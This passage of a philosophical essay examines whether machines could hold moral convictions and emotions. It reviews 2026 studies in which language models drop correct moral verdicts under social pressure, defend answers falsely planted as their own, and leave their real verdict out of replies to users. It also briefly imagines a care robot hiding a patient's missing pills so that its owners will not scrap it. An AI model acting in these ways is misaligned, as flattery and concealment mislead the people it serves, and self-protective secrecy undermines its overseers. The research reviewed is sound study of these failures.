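The philosophers Jennifer Corns and Robert Cowan dispute the claim that emotions must motivate, citing evidence that people can be in a pleasant or unpleasant state without wanting to do anything about it. Wang replies that emotions motivate because they are tendencies to act towards a goal, whatever they feel like. Compassion, for instance, is a tendency to relieve someone's suffering. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the feeling less important. If the tendency to help is what motivates a compassionate person, a machine with the same tendency might have the motive without the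 feeling.

Depression is a harder case for internalists. Suppose the assistant has been severely depressed for months. She knows that the woman may be in danger and thinks she ought to ring the doctor, but she lies on the sofa all afternoon and feels no motivation to do it. It would be strange to tell her that she does not really think she ought to ring. She would probably give the same verdict, for the same reasons, as when she was well.

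An internalist can say that she is slightly motivated but her depression overwhelms the motive. That may be true of many depressed people, and guilt about not ringing would be a sign of it. But if she feels no guilt and makes no effort, the only reason to believe in the hidden motive is that the theory requires it. Many internalists therefore claim only that moral judgements motivate people in normal conditions. Wang similarly holds that a judgement only has to motivate someone when the emotional dispositions behind it become actual emotions. These versions are more plausible, but they allow the assistant to judge sincerely without being motivated.

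The philosopher Linda Zagzebski also limits the claim to judgements made face to face with the act, such as "that is contemptible", which she thinks express an emotion and so motivate. She thinks judgements about duty or what one ought to do are more abstract, and people can make them without emotion. Swan (2004), in *Moral Judgment and Emotions*, objects that people can express an attitude without having it. An ungrateful guest who says "thank you" has still expressed gratitude. Similarly, someone who calls an act contemptible presents herself as feeling contempt, whether or not she feels any.

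Emotion may not be the main link between conviction and action. In three studies of campus disputes, including a strike by graduate assistants, Morgan found that people with stronger convictions were more willing to take part largely because they felt obliged to. Anticipated pride helped explain the link in only one of the studies, and anticipated regret at not taking part helped in none. A later study found a role for both emotions. A sense of obligation may itself involve feeling, but these results give externalists and rationalists some grounds to argue that the thought of a duty can move people too.

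### Whether firmness in a machine would be conviction

Stable refusal and resistance to pressure are not enough for conviction. A pill dispenser with a time lock is firmer than almost any human carer, but it makes no judgements.

Accepting a loss seems to be stronger evidence of conviction, but a machine loses something by refusing only if it has something at stake. A parking meter, for example, loses nothing when it rejects a foreign coin. If an artificial assistant cared about helping the woman and risked losing her trust by ringing the doctor, it would face a real loss. But it is as hard to establish whether the assistant cares in this way as whether it has a conviction.

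Giving a language model Skitka's survey would not settle the matter either, because the model has learned from a lot of text in which people describe their convictions. Its pattern of behaviour is probably better evidence. A machine with something like a conviction should keep its verdict when its developer permits the act, as people do with their moral convictions. It should resist someone who merely repeats a demand but reconsider when it learns something morally relevant. Skitka and colleagues report a somewhat similar pattern in people, whose moral convictions tend to resist practical arguments but are more open to moral ones.

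### Language models under pressure

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether language models keep their moral verdicts when people disagree with them. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine older models questions with two possible answers, then told them that experts or most people preferred one of the answers. On moral questions, the models abandoned an answer that the test counted as correct 37.1 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 36.8 per cent of the time. They were more discriminating on factual questions, where they abandoned correct answers 31.8 per cent of the time and corrected wrong ones 40.2 per cent of the time. The models differed greatly. GPT-4o abandoned correct moral answers 13.1 per cent of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so 68.2 per cent of the time.

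Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models respond to moral pressure regardless of its direction. However, the models' original moral answers were correct only 50.3 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. If the models could not identify the correct answers by the test's standards to begin with, we should not expect them to distinguish good pressure from bad.

Some of the instability may have nothing to do with pressure. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered people's accounts of everyday conflicts. Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted changed 11.6 per cent of the verdicts. But adding that a conversation took place over breakfast changed 6.9 per cent, and rewording the question as "Am I at fault?" changed 21.3 per cent. A model that changes its verdict because of a detail as irrelevant as breakfast had little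 conviction in that verdict even before it came under pressure.

Newer models seem to hold their moral positions more firmly. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas, using a seven-point answer scale. The models moved readily towards a nearby position when given an argument for it, but much less towards a distant one. In 157 trials where the argument recommended a position at least four points away, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted that position, although its answers moved somewhat towards it.

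In another test, seven of the models discussed the dilemmas with three copies of themselves that the researchers had told to take particular positions. When all three copies disagreed, the five more capable models lost most of their confidence in their original answer in 41.5 per cent of trials, compared with 91.5 per cent for the two less capable ones. An ally also helped three of the more capable models, which were more confident when one copy supported them and two opposed them than when all three agreed. The students in the torture experiment responded similarly, though the measures are too different to say which group was firmer.

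In one test, Wang and Koch falsely told each model that it had previously given an answer it did not favour. GPT-4o then preferred this planted answer 90 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 19 per cent and GPT-5.4 12 per cent. When a model accepted the planted answer, the researchers argued for its original one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the planted answer in 47 per cent of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 27 per cent. They were defending a moral position they had never reached themselves, so persistence under challenge is poor evidence of conviction unless we know where the position came from. People also defend positions because they have already committed to them, which is a reason to be careful about crediting them with conviction too.

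The students who gave way over torture had apparently changed their minds, but a model can keep its verdict and leave it out of its reply to the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. All seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave significantly different verdicts when replying to the person than when judging the story independently. Often a model had judged that the person was in the wrong but left this out of its reply.

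A single figure for how often a model changes its answer therefore means little. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 trials on eleven leading models. A model's rank when users asserted the opposite verdict barely predicted its rank when users only questioned its verdict. On questions with a true answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work. It counts in the assistant's favour if it changes its mind about the pills because the woman explains that she has discussed the risks with a cardiologist.

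### Firm and mistaken

Even when the cause is good, conviction can also make people worse at reading evidence and harder to correct. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) describes seven experiments in which 3,570 people in France evaluated scientific reports about discrimination in academic hiring. People with a stronger moral commitment to gender equality were more likely to conclude that a report showed discrimination against women even when its evidence pointed the other way.

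Conviction can also make people care less about how an outcome is reached. Skitka and Houston told people about a criminal defendant who was either executed after a fair trial or killed by a vigilante before the trial began. People who were sure he was guilty thought his death equally fair in both cases. Only those who were unsure of his guilt cared whether he had been tried.

Stronger convictions would not necessarily make a machine a better judge. An assistant with an unshakeable conviction that nobody should ever stop taking heart medication would stand up to a bullying daughter, but it would also dismiss a woman's good reasons for stopping. Human carers make this mistake too, though not all about the same thing, whereas a company could install the same assistant, with the same mistaken conviction, in a million homes.

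## What would count as an emotion in a machine

The second premise is that an artificial agent can have states that play the role emotion plays in human moral judgement. People call machines "emotional" for at least four reasons. A machine may recognise emotions in others, display signs of emotion, have internal states that affect it as emotions affect people, or feel something. In humans these usually go together, but machines can have some without the others. Picard (2003) used the example of Macintosh computers, which displayed a smile when they started up successfully, although few people thought the computers were pleased.

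### Reading a face and making one

Suppose the care assistant is a robot with a camera and a screen for a face. When it finds the pills, its software classifies the woman's expression as frightened, and the screen shows a worried frown. The robot then tells her that keeping the secret would be wrong. It says this only because its manufacturer programmed it to object whenever someone hides more than a week's medication. If an engineer covered the camera and switched off the screen, the robot would give the same verdict. It recognised one emotion and displayed another, but neither affected its verdict.

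The engineer could change the rule so that the robot objects only if the woman looks frightened. Recognising her fear would then affect the robot's verdict, but only as evidence about her. A detective can use a victim's fear as a clue without being afraid. The robot's judgement would be emotional in the way human judgements are only if the state that influenced it were the robot's own response to the case.

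*Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of the research, similarly distinguishes recognising emotions from building emotion states into a system's own decision-making, and adds that such a system need not feel anything. Pereira and Lopes (2020), in *Cognition with or Without Emotions?*, predict that computers will never be fearful or sad but will contain something that plays the role of fear or sadness. They think this role is to prepare for what might happen, which a machine could do by working out the consequences of different choices. But a frightened person also finds it hard to think about anything else, remembers the danger afterwards, and wants to get away before doing whatever she had planned. A machine state that had none of these effects, such as a chess program's calculation of future moves, would be closer to a prediction than to fear.

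### A simulated baby

BabyX is a simulated 18-month-old baby that people can interact with on a screen. Its developers at Soul Machines based its emotions on research into mammal brains. Six simple circuits, including ones for joy, fear and distress, control the levels of eight simulated brain chemicals. When its simulated cortisol rises, BabyX's heart and breathing speed up. It can learn to associate objects with emotions, and it remembers emotional events better than dull ones. It can also become frightened of something it expects to happen.

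The same company made an avatar of an adult that shows emotions by following rules that people wrote, such as looking worried if the user is angry. Users often worried that they had hurt its feelings. The philosopher John Danaher argues that if a robot behaves roughly like a being with moral status, we have sufficient grounds to give it the same status, because behaviour is our evidence that anyone else feels anything. BabyX's developers, who know how both systems work, disagree. They think the adult avatar deserves no moral consideration, and that BabyX doesn't deserve any yet but might eventually if they make it more like a real brain.

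The developers seem right that the mechanism matters. If we know that someone typed in "if the user is angry, look worried", we can fully explain the worried look without supposing that anything is worried. The developers were asking what people might owe BabyX, but the mechanism also matters to whether a machine could judge right and wrong. The adult's worried look has no effect on what the adult learns, remembers or does next, so it could not influence a verdict. BabyX's fear affects all three, and a similar mechanism could influence the verdicts of a machine that could also think about right and wrong. The difference is one of degree, though, because BabyX's basic circuits are also rules that connect a stimulus to a response. They resemble emotions more closely because they affect so many other things.

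### What each theory of emotion requires

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks emotions are evaluative judgements. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, quotes her account of anger, on which I am angry if I believe that someone willingly did serious damage to me, or to someone or something close to me, and that it would be right to punish them. A machine would need these beliefs to be angry. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that nothing prevents ChatGPT from having them. Language models can check whether a story meets these conditions, and can withdraw an accusation after learning that the damage was an accident. It is much less clear that they have anyone close to them on whose behalf they could be angry.

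Appraisal theorists think that emotions arise when an organism evaluates an event against its goals, its norms and its ability to cope. These evaluations can be quick and unconscious, so a machine would not need full beliefs, but it would need goals and a process that compared events with them. Engineers can build both. *Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025) describes a design in which an agent's needs and its memories of earlier emotional episodes produce states that influence its choices, without the agent having to ascribe feelings to itself. If appraisals and their effects are enough for emotion, machines like this could have simple emotions now, but many appraisal theorists would also require bodily changes and feelings.

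Another theory is that emotions are tendencies to act that take priority over the agent's other motives. Díaz and Blatter find it hard to deny that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, have motivational states in a functional sense. Priority cannot be enough, because a lift's emergency brake overrides the lift's other controls and is not afraid of falling. The tendency also has to be flexible, so that a frightened agent runs if it can and hides if it can't. Some programs that play video games already come close to having such flexible tendencies.

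The bodily theory is much harder for a machine to satisfy. William James held that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes as they happen. A machine would need a body that reacted to events, sensors to detect the reactions, and the feeling itself. Robots have the first two to a limited extent. BabyX's racing heart is only simulated, and a language model doesn't have even a simulated heart. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) compares a low battery to hunger, then asks what distinguishes a robot with a low battery from one that feels bad about it, a question with no agreed answer.

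On Döring's theory, a machine would need conscious states that present things as good or bad to have emotions. Representing value seems easier than being conscious of it. Díaz and Blatter imagine a "morally-trained" Alexa that has learned from many people's evaluations and expresses anger at an offensive remark. This response could give the speaker a good reason to think again. But Alexa might only be predicting what people would find offensive, like the friend in Döring's example who correctly guesses that something is funny without being amused.

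The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks that the brain constructs emotions. *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops* (2025) quotes her definition of an emotion as what the brain takes bodily sensations to mean in the circumstances. Birch writes in *Emotionless animals?* (2023) that Barrett's theory links emotions to abstract concepts about what society expects, which other animals probably lack, so it suggests that only humans have emotions. Language models, by contrast, can describe in detail when society expects people to feel ashamed, but they have no bodily sensations to interpret. A robot that combined a language model with sensors for its own condition might meet Barrett's requirements better than a dog does, which many people would see as a reason to doubt the theory.

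Barrett responds to the problem about animals by arguing that whether a creature has an emotion depends on the interpreter's perspective. Birch considers this unpromising, and it would be even less promising for machines, since a computer would be happy whenever someone interpreted its smile as happiness. Birch prefers to drop the requirement that emotion concepts be abstract and to treat them more like concepts of smells. That would make it easier to attribute emotions to dogs, but not to a machine with no sensations.

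### Vaidya's case for anger without feeling

Vaidya argues that a machine could be angry without having feelings or living parts. The usual objection is that anything with emotions must be able to feel, and machines can't. Vaidya responds with an example of someone controlling an emotion. Suppose that someone harms Carlos, who uses breathing exercises to calm his body until he feels almost nothing. Carlos still judges that the other person harmed him, and he may later decide to act on that judgement. Vaidya concludes that Carlos is still angry, and that neither feelings nor bodily changes are essential to anger.

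Vaidya's argument for machine emotions then has four premises:

1. Machines will eventually have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is a mark of access consciousness, the kind that makes information available for reasoning and action.
3. Access consciousness brings the ability to make judgements, reason from them and act on them.
4. Some emotions, such as anger, are essentially judgements.

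If all four are true, machines can have some emotions. Vaidya does not think they can have all of them, because rage, sympathy, empathy and compassion cannot exist without being felt.

Someone might object that Carlos's anger turns into a different kind of anger as he calms down, so each kind still has its own feeling. Vaidya replies that this would mean a new kind of anger for every small drop in Carlos's heart rate, which is far too many. Someone else might insist that Carlos must feel at least a little angry. Vaidya denies this because Carlos can keep his attention on the judgement while everything else fades.

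But it would be just as natural for Carlos to say, "I'm not angry any more, but what she did was wrong." If he said that, his judgement would have outlasted his anger. And even if he is still angry, he can feel anger and has learned to subdue it. The usual objection to machine emotions is that machines lack the capacity to feel, and Carlos has never lost that capacity. So his case doesn't show that something incapable of feeling could be angry.

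Vaidya's theory also has trouble with cases like Fiona's fear of frogs. People in her position do not judge that they are in danger, so Vaidya thinks they need not be afraid and may only have a feeling like fear. Vaidya therefore has to count Fiona as unafraid, in addition to counting a calm man as angry.

Other philosophers doubt that machines can make judgements at all. John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by looking up the symbols in a table. Searle thought that the man does not understand his answers, and that computers do not understand theirs. Anandi Hattiangadi argues that language models do not understand language either, because they lack the internal structure needed to work out the meanings of new sentences from the meanings of their words. Vaidya replies that understanding can be incomplete, and that even the man with the table may have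 a little. He also suggests that a self-driving car makes a judgement of a sort when it decides whether to brake. But this standard for judgement is too low to help his argument, because anger requires an idea of what it is to wrong someone, and a car can brake for a pedestrian without having that idea.

Using Vaidya's theory to defend emotional machines as moral judges raises another difficulty. The kind of anger it describes, like the righteous anger that Cowie described, already includes a moral judgement, so it cannot help a machine reach that judgement. The theory also implies that a machine without feelings cannot have empathy or compassion, which are among the emotions that psychopaths and patients with certain brain injuries mainly lack. An assistant could have Vaidya's kind of anger and still lack the emotions that matter most when it finds the pills.

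### Machines with something to lose

A machine might judge that the woman was in danger and have no stake in whether she lived. The neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, point out that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are. Living things die unless they keep conditions inside their bodies within certain limits, a process called homeostasis. Man and Damasio think that feelings are how a mind registers the state of the body it depends on. They propose robots that have to keep themselves in working order, with soft bodies that can be damaged and sensors that monitor their condition. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they think today's robots don't need feelings because people keep them powered and repaired.

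Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested part of the idea on a network that recognised handwritten digits. Low digits could slow the network's learning and high digits could speed it up. At regular intervals, the network tested which learning speed would have worked better on recent examples, then accepted or refused a digit's effect. The researchers kept swapping the labels, so that zeros might become nines. When they did this very often, the accuracy of an ordinary network with a fixed learning speed fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network continued to improve. The ordinary network did slightly better when the labels stayed the same. So making a machine's own functioning depend on its accuracy can be useful, but this is no evidence that the network cared about anything. The researchers also didn't compare it with the standard methods for adjusting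 the learning speed automatically.

A later experiment is more relevant to morality. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave one simulated agent access to food and made a second agent depend on the first for it. The first agent learned to keep its own energy at the right level. When it could only observe its partner's energy, it hardly ever shared. When the researchers made the partner's distress count towards its own, at half weight, it learned to pass food to the partner. An agent that both observed its partner's energy and shared its distress was more selective, giving food when the partner was hungry.

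In another version, the agent had to infer its partner's energy from outward signs that stood for emotional expressions. It learned to read them by comparing its own signs with its own energy. When the agent only read its partner's state, it had no reason to respond to the partner's need, and pairs survived for about 350 steps. They survived for about 2,150 steps when the partner's distress became partly the agent's own, and for at least 2,600 when the agent both read its partner's state and shared its distress.

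However, the researchers had made this result very likely. They show that in the simplest game, an agent that wanted only to regulate its own energy would always do best to eat. The agent began to help when they changed what it regulated. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller system, and explains that the partner's need could not influence the agent's choices without the coupling. When Sanyal cut the connection or fed the agent false information about its partner, it stopped helping. If staying alive used more energy, none of the coupling strengths Sanyal tried could rescue the partner. Sanyal does not claim that the agent had empathy. These experiments suggest that a machine that looks after itself will not automatically care about others, and that someone has to build that concern in.

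Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, they argue that a vulnerable, mortal agent should try to keep as many future options open as possible. Because others can widen its options, the agent would often have reason to protect them, and it might come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. They have not yet tested this framework. It may explain why two robots that repair each other would cooperate, but it gives a robot less reason to care for the woman with the pills, who can do very little for it and isn't being reliable. People who need care are often the least useful partners, so a carer's concern for them should not depend on their usefulness.

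A strong interest in self-preservation could even make the robot a worse judge. If it had overlooked the missing pills for two weeks and feared that its owners would scrap it, it would have a motive, unrelated to the woman's wishes, to keep the secret. To address such worries, Man and Damasio propose giving robots empathy as well, so that their feelings depend on the feelings of others. This might work, but the robot's moral judgements would then depend mostly on empathy.

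Concern probably does not have to begin with self-maintenance either. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes several views that connect feeling with how living things keep themselves alive, and a functionalist reply that this may be true of human consciousness without being true of all consciousness. One can say the same about caring. A dying man may care whether someone will water his apple tree next summer, though it will make no difference to his survival. Perhaps he could only have come to care about the tree because he was a living creature with needs, but that would not rule out something else coming to care in another way. Díaz and Blatter suggest that developers could give machines other basic goals, such as companionship or acceptance, though they knew of no system with such motivations.

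### The sense of "emotion" the argument needs

Existing machines each have some of what an emotional judge would need. BabyX has states that affect its memory, learning and behaviour, but no idea of right and wrong. Yoshida and Man's agents respond to a partner's distress, but only by passing food. Language models can discuss right and wrong at length, and The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* mentions research suggesting that one of them, Claude, has equivalents of emotion that help it solve complex problems.

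The argument requires functional emotion in a fairly demanding sense. The state has to be the machine's own response to the case, and it has to depend on something the machine is concerned about, such as the woman's welfare. It also has to affect what the machine notices, how it reasons and what it is inclined to do, so that without the state the machine would sometimes reach a different verdict. The state has to be distinct from the verdict, because otherwise it could not help to produce the verdict. Whether the machine must also feel the emotion depends on the third premise.

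## Systems designed to reach moral verdicts through emotion

Since at least 2009, engineers have been building systems that give emotion a part in moral decisions. Most of these systems are small programs that predate current language models, and their designers chose the important numbers by hand. A designer can make an artificial emotion push a decision in any direction, so showing that it affects decisions proves little. It matters more whether the emotion gives the machine morally relevant information or only reproduces a human tendency that the designer put in. For example, people tend to be kinder to attractive patients, but copying this tendency would not make a care robot a better judge.

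### Six patients who refused treatment

The most detailed of these systems, Moral Coppélia, began as a program for medical ethics with no emotions. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, gave it three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy (weight 1), to avoid harm (0.74) and to do good (0.52). Each possible action gets a number from −1 to 1 for how far it serves or damages each duty. The program multiplies these numbers by the weights and adds up the results:

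Moral score = (1 × autonomy) + (0.74 × avoiding harm) + (0.52 × doing good)

In one of their cases, a patient has an irrational fear of medication and refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. The carer can accept his decision or try again to persuade him. Trying again scores −0.5 for autonomy and 1 for each of the other duties, so its moral score is −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76. Accepting his decision scores −0.76, so the program recommends trying again.

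Another patient refuses the same antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. His decision is fully autonomous, so accepting it scores 1 for autonomy, but the total for accepting it is still 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26. The program would have recommended trying to change his mind, whereas the ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock thought the carer should accept his decision. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives two extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy.

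With this rule, the program reached the same verdicts as Buchanan and Brock in all six cases that Pontier and Hoorn tried. But six cases are few, and the designers had added the rule to fit one of them. The program only narrowly got another right. In that case, a man with a disfiguring growth on his face refuses simple surgery, and the program chooses trying again only if doing good has a weight above 0.5. The weight is 0.52. The numbers for each action also came from Buchanan and Brock's analysis, so people had already decided how autonomous each patient was, which is often the hardest part.

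In *Moral Coppélia*, Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues describe a later version that adds justice as a fourth duty and does more of the assessment itself. It estimates whether a person can make a meaningful choice by multiplying scores for how well informed she is, how well she can think and how far she has reflected, so a zero for any of them makes the result zero. Suppose the woman with the sewing box wrongly believes that she has already taken her pills. Her score for information would be close to zero, so the program would treat her refusal as barely autonomous, however clearly she can reason. The program also considers her privacy and her physical and mental integrity, which telling her daughter might damage. Pontier and colleagues report that this version agreed with the verdicts of Dutch health courts, but they do not say how many. In some of the cases, the courts had allowed coercion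 so that patients could make better choices later.

Emotion played no part in the six medical verdicts, which are the clearest evidence that the program can match human experts.

### Adding a feeling to the sum

Pontier and colleagues brought in emotion by connecting the moral program to Silicon Coppélia, a model of how an artificial agent might respond emotionally to people. (Hoorn, Baier and colleagues (2023), in *Silicon Coppélia and the Formalization of the Affective Process*, later published a full formal version of that model.) The combined program has beliefs about how each action would make it feel. For instance, it might believe that shoplifting would bring excitement at a level of 0.6. Its current emotions also persist to some extent, which the program represents with a number β:

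Expected emotion = (1 − β) × believed emotion + β × current emotion

The program then compares the expected emotions with the desired ones. The closer they are, the higher the action's score for expected emotional state. Finally, it chooses the action with the highest expected satisfaction, which is a weighted sum of the action's moral score, its usefulness for the agent's own goals and its score for expected emotional state.

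Pontier and colleagues wanted to explain why most people would divert the runaway trolley but not push the man off the footbridge. They regard the two dilemmas as logically identical, so the moral score is the same for both, but the emotional score can differ. The following invented numbers illustrate this.

Suppose the agent is calm, wants to feel no distress, and has a β of 0.2. It believes that pushing the man would cause distress of 1, diverting the trolley 0.25 and doing nothing 0.5. Since it is calm now, it expects 80 per cent of these amounts, which are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4. Subtracting each from 1 gives the emotional scores. If the agent's own goals make no difference, and morality and emotion each have a weight of one half, the results are:

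| Action | Moral score | Emotional score | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Push the man | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Like most people, the agent would divert the trolley but would not push the man. If the weight of morality rose to 0.75, it would push him.

However, the emotion has not changed the agent's moral score for pushing, which is still higher than its score for doing nothing. The agent resembles someone who thinks he ought to push the man but can't bring himself to do it, whereas most people who refuse to push think that pushing would be wrong. The formula also counts every unpleasant feeling, including those that have nothing to do with morality. If the care assistant hated awkward phone calls, this would lower the score for ringing the doctor just as much as a well-founded worry about betraying the woman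 would. The emotion therefore affects what the agent does without giving it any information about right and wrong.

A designer could fix part of this by letting the distress change the moral score. The agent would then treat its distress as a sign that pushing violates some duty missing from its list, which is closer to Döring's view that emotions are perceptions of value. But the designer would need a reason to think the distress was a reliable sign.

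Pontier and colleagues also tested the program on crime. They asked 153 people how likely they would be to make a criminal choice in four situations. They also measured how honest and humble the people were, how risky each choice seemed to them, and how bad it would make them feel. The researchers adjusted the program to fit half of the data and used it to predict the other half. It predicted best when it combined morality, self-interest and emotion. This is some evidence that emotion affects what people do when they are tempted, but predicting people's choices does not show that the program can judge whether those choices are wrong.

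Pontier and Hoorn seem to have seen the danger of giving emotion too much influence. They thought a program advising doctors should follow a strict ethical code and always base its final decision on moral reasoning. They suggested giving morality a bit less weight in companion robots and virtual characters, partly because people may find morally perfect characters boring.

### Closeness, means and kinship

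Pontier and colleagues think that people refuse to push the man because he is standing close by. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) partly supports this, reporting research in which people were less willing to sacrifice someone for the greater good when they felt physically closer to that person. But it is hard to see why a few metres should make killing someone worse, so a machine that copies people's reluctance is copying a bias if closeness is the whole explanation.

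Suppose a nurse has to choose between feeding five patients and helping one who needs the toilet. Most people would presumably feed the five. Pontier and colleagues, who give this example, then imagine that the one patient is the nurse's young daughter. The nurse would feel that she should help her daughter, but the other five could reasonably complain.

A model can also separate the two trolley dilemmas without emotion. In *A Model of Empathy to Shape Trolley Problem Moral Judgements*, Wilson and Scheutz gave each event in a dilemma a positive or negative value, and increased its size if the event was a means to the goal rather than a side effect. Pushing the man is a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death of the person on the side track does not help to save anyone. Across six versions of the dilemma, the model's scores correlated at 0.949 with how permissible people thought each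 act was. Wilson and Scheutz ranked the values by intuition and marked the means by hand, so this does not prove that people judge in the same way. But a machine would not need emotion to give the usual answers, and whether a person is harmed as a means or as a side effect is more likely to be morally relevant than how far away he is.

Wilson and Scheutz then added empathy to explain why people's answers depend on who is on the side track. In their model, a death counts more if the victim is a relative of the person deciding or a two-year-old. The weight of a relative's death is multiplied by 1 plus a constant times the proportion of shared genes. If the constant were 2, the death of one's child would count twice as much as a stranger's, because parents and children share half their genes. The model's results correlated at 0.85 with the proportion of people who would divert the trolley. The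 model also reproduced people's reluctance to sacrifice a member of their own group.

This is a success for a model of human psychology, but it would be worrying in a robot that had to choose which patient to help first. Some partiality is reasonable, since parents have special duties to their children. But the model treats a parent's loyalty and favouritism towards one's own group as the same kind of closeness, so its empathy can't help a machine tell them apart.

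Some designers still choose such weights by hand. In *Can Generative AI Co-Evolve with Human Guidance and Display Non-Utilitarian Moral Behavior?*, Lahoz-Beltra (2026) used ChatGPT to design and program several artificial moral agents, including one based on brain regions involved in emotion. Each region's response is its weight multiplied by the intensity of the situation, with some random variation. In cases of harm, half of the agent's moral score comes from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area that was damaged in the patients who were more willing to push the man. Simulated damage reduces this region's weight from 0.9 to 0.3, which, without the random variation, would lower the agent's score in the most intense case from 0.81 to 0.51. This drop follows from the chosen numbers, so it cannot be evidence that the region matters for morality. It also does not match the real patients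 very well, since they gave normal answers to many moral questions.

### A robot that disarms itself

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam introduced a guilt variable that military robots could use to respond to mistakes in *An ethical adaptor* (2009). *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) explains how it works in a simulation. Another part of the program, the ethical governor, first blocks any attack that would break the laws of war, such as bombing enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. Guilt increases after an attack if the damage is worse than the robot predicted, or if humans criticise what it did.

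In their example, a robot helicopter drops a guided bomb and expects no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a nearby building. Each death adds 1 point of guilt. The robot gets another 50 points because the deaths exceeded what it had expected and the target could justify, and 25 because the damage to the building did too. The program then multiplies the total by 0.75, because the mission is of medium importance:

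0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75

This is enough to switch off the robot's guided bombs. The robot then attacks a second target with less destructive missiles and kills more civilians. Its guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and all its weapons switch off, though it can still carry out reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission unless a human operator overrides it.

Arkin and colleagues say that the robot does not feel guilty and that the numbers are arbitrary placeholders. Still, the example shows that the guilt variable is mostly an error count, measuring how badly the robot's predictions have failed. If the robot had expected the two deaths and the target had justified them, the deaths would have added only 1.5 points. The variable is useful as a measure of the robot's reliability, because a robot that has just misjudged a bomb probably should not drop another.

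The importance of the mission also reduces the robot's guilt in two ways. A more important target justifies more damage, and a more important mission reduces the guilt for any remaining damage. The robot gets half as much guilt on the most important missions as on the least important ones. People also tend to forgive themselves more easily when they believe in their cause, and the designers have written that excuse into the formula.

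Guilt makes people want to apologise and repair the harm, whereas in this robot it only takes away weapons. This restriction makes sense in war, because holding fire is often the safer mistake. A similar restriction would work less well for the care assistant. If guilt over a needless call to the doctor made the assistant less willing to ring again, it might say nothing when the woman was in danger.

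Gomila and Amengual (2012), in *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents*, use Arkin's approach as an example of keeping a robot's behaviour within permissible limits. They distinguish this from full moral autonomy, which they think requires the robot to have its own motivations. Moral emotions could then arise from those motivations as the robot dealt with others.

### Learning from a cry of pain

Another approach is to let the machine learn its moral reactions. In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose a robot with simulated hormones and bodily needs, so that some things are good or bad for it from the start. It would develop through contact with people and have simple versions of hope, fear, frustration and relief. Shame would be the expectation of blame or scorn from others, and pride the expectation of praise.

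The robot would also learn by watching. If it saw one person hit another, who then cried out, it would connect the blow with the cry and value hitting less, much as it would if it had hit someone itself and seen the reaction. To respond well in new situations, it would also need to see who caused what, remember the consequences of actions, and work out people's goals to tell helping from hindering. Balkenius and colleagues did not build this robot, so there are no verdicts to compare with human ones.

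Of all these designs, this one is the most likely to let emotion contribute moral information. The robot can learn something about the victim from the cry that its designers did not have to put in, so it could discover that a certain joke hurts someone even if no rule mentions jokes. However, people can be distressed without being wronged. A child may scream at a vaccination, and the woman may be upset when the assistant honestly explains the risk of stopping her pills. The robot's understanding of goals would help with these cases, but the robot would also need some idea of when causing distress is justified.

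The robot could also learn the wrong lesson. Balkenius and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that sees someone being hit might come to value the victim less, classing her as the kind of person who gets hit. They also cite an experiment in which children who had watched an adult attack a doll became more likely to attack it themselves. A robot trained in the woman's home might learn from her daughter that shouting is the way to get an old woman to take her pills.

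Balkenius and colleagues accept that the robot's morality would depend on where it spent its formative years. They think it would still be moral in the sense of acting consistently with its own emotional and causal appraisals, which they distinguish from doing what is ultimately right. Consistency is a low standard, since a bigot can meet it. They also admit that the robot would struggle with symbolic wrongs, such as flying a flag upside down in a community that considers this terrible.

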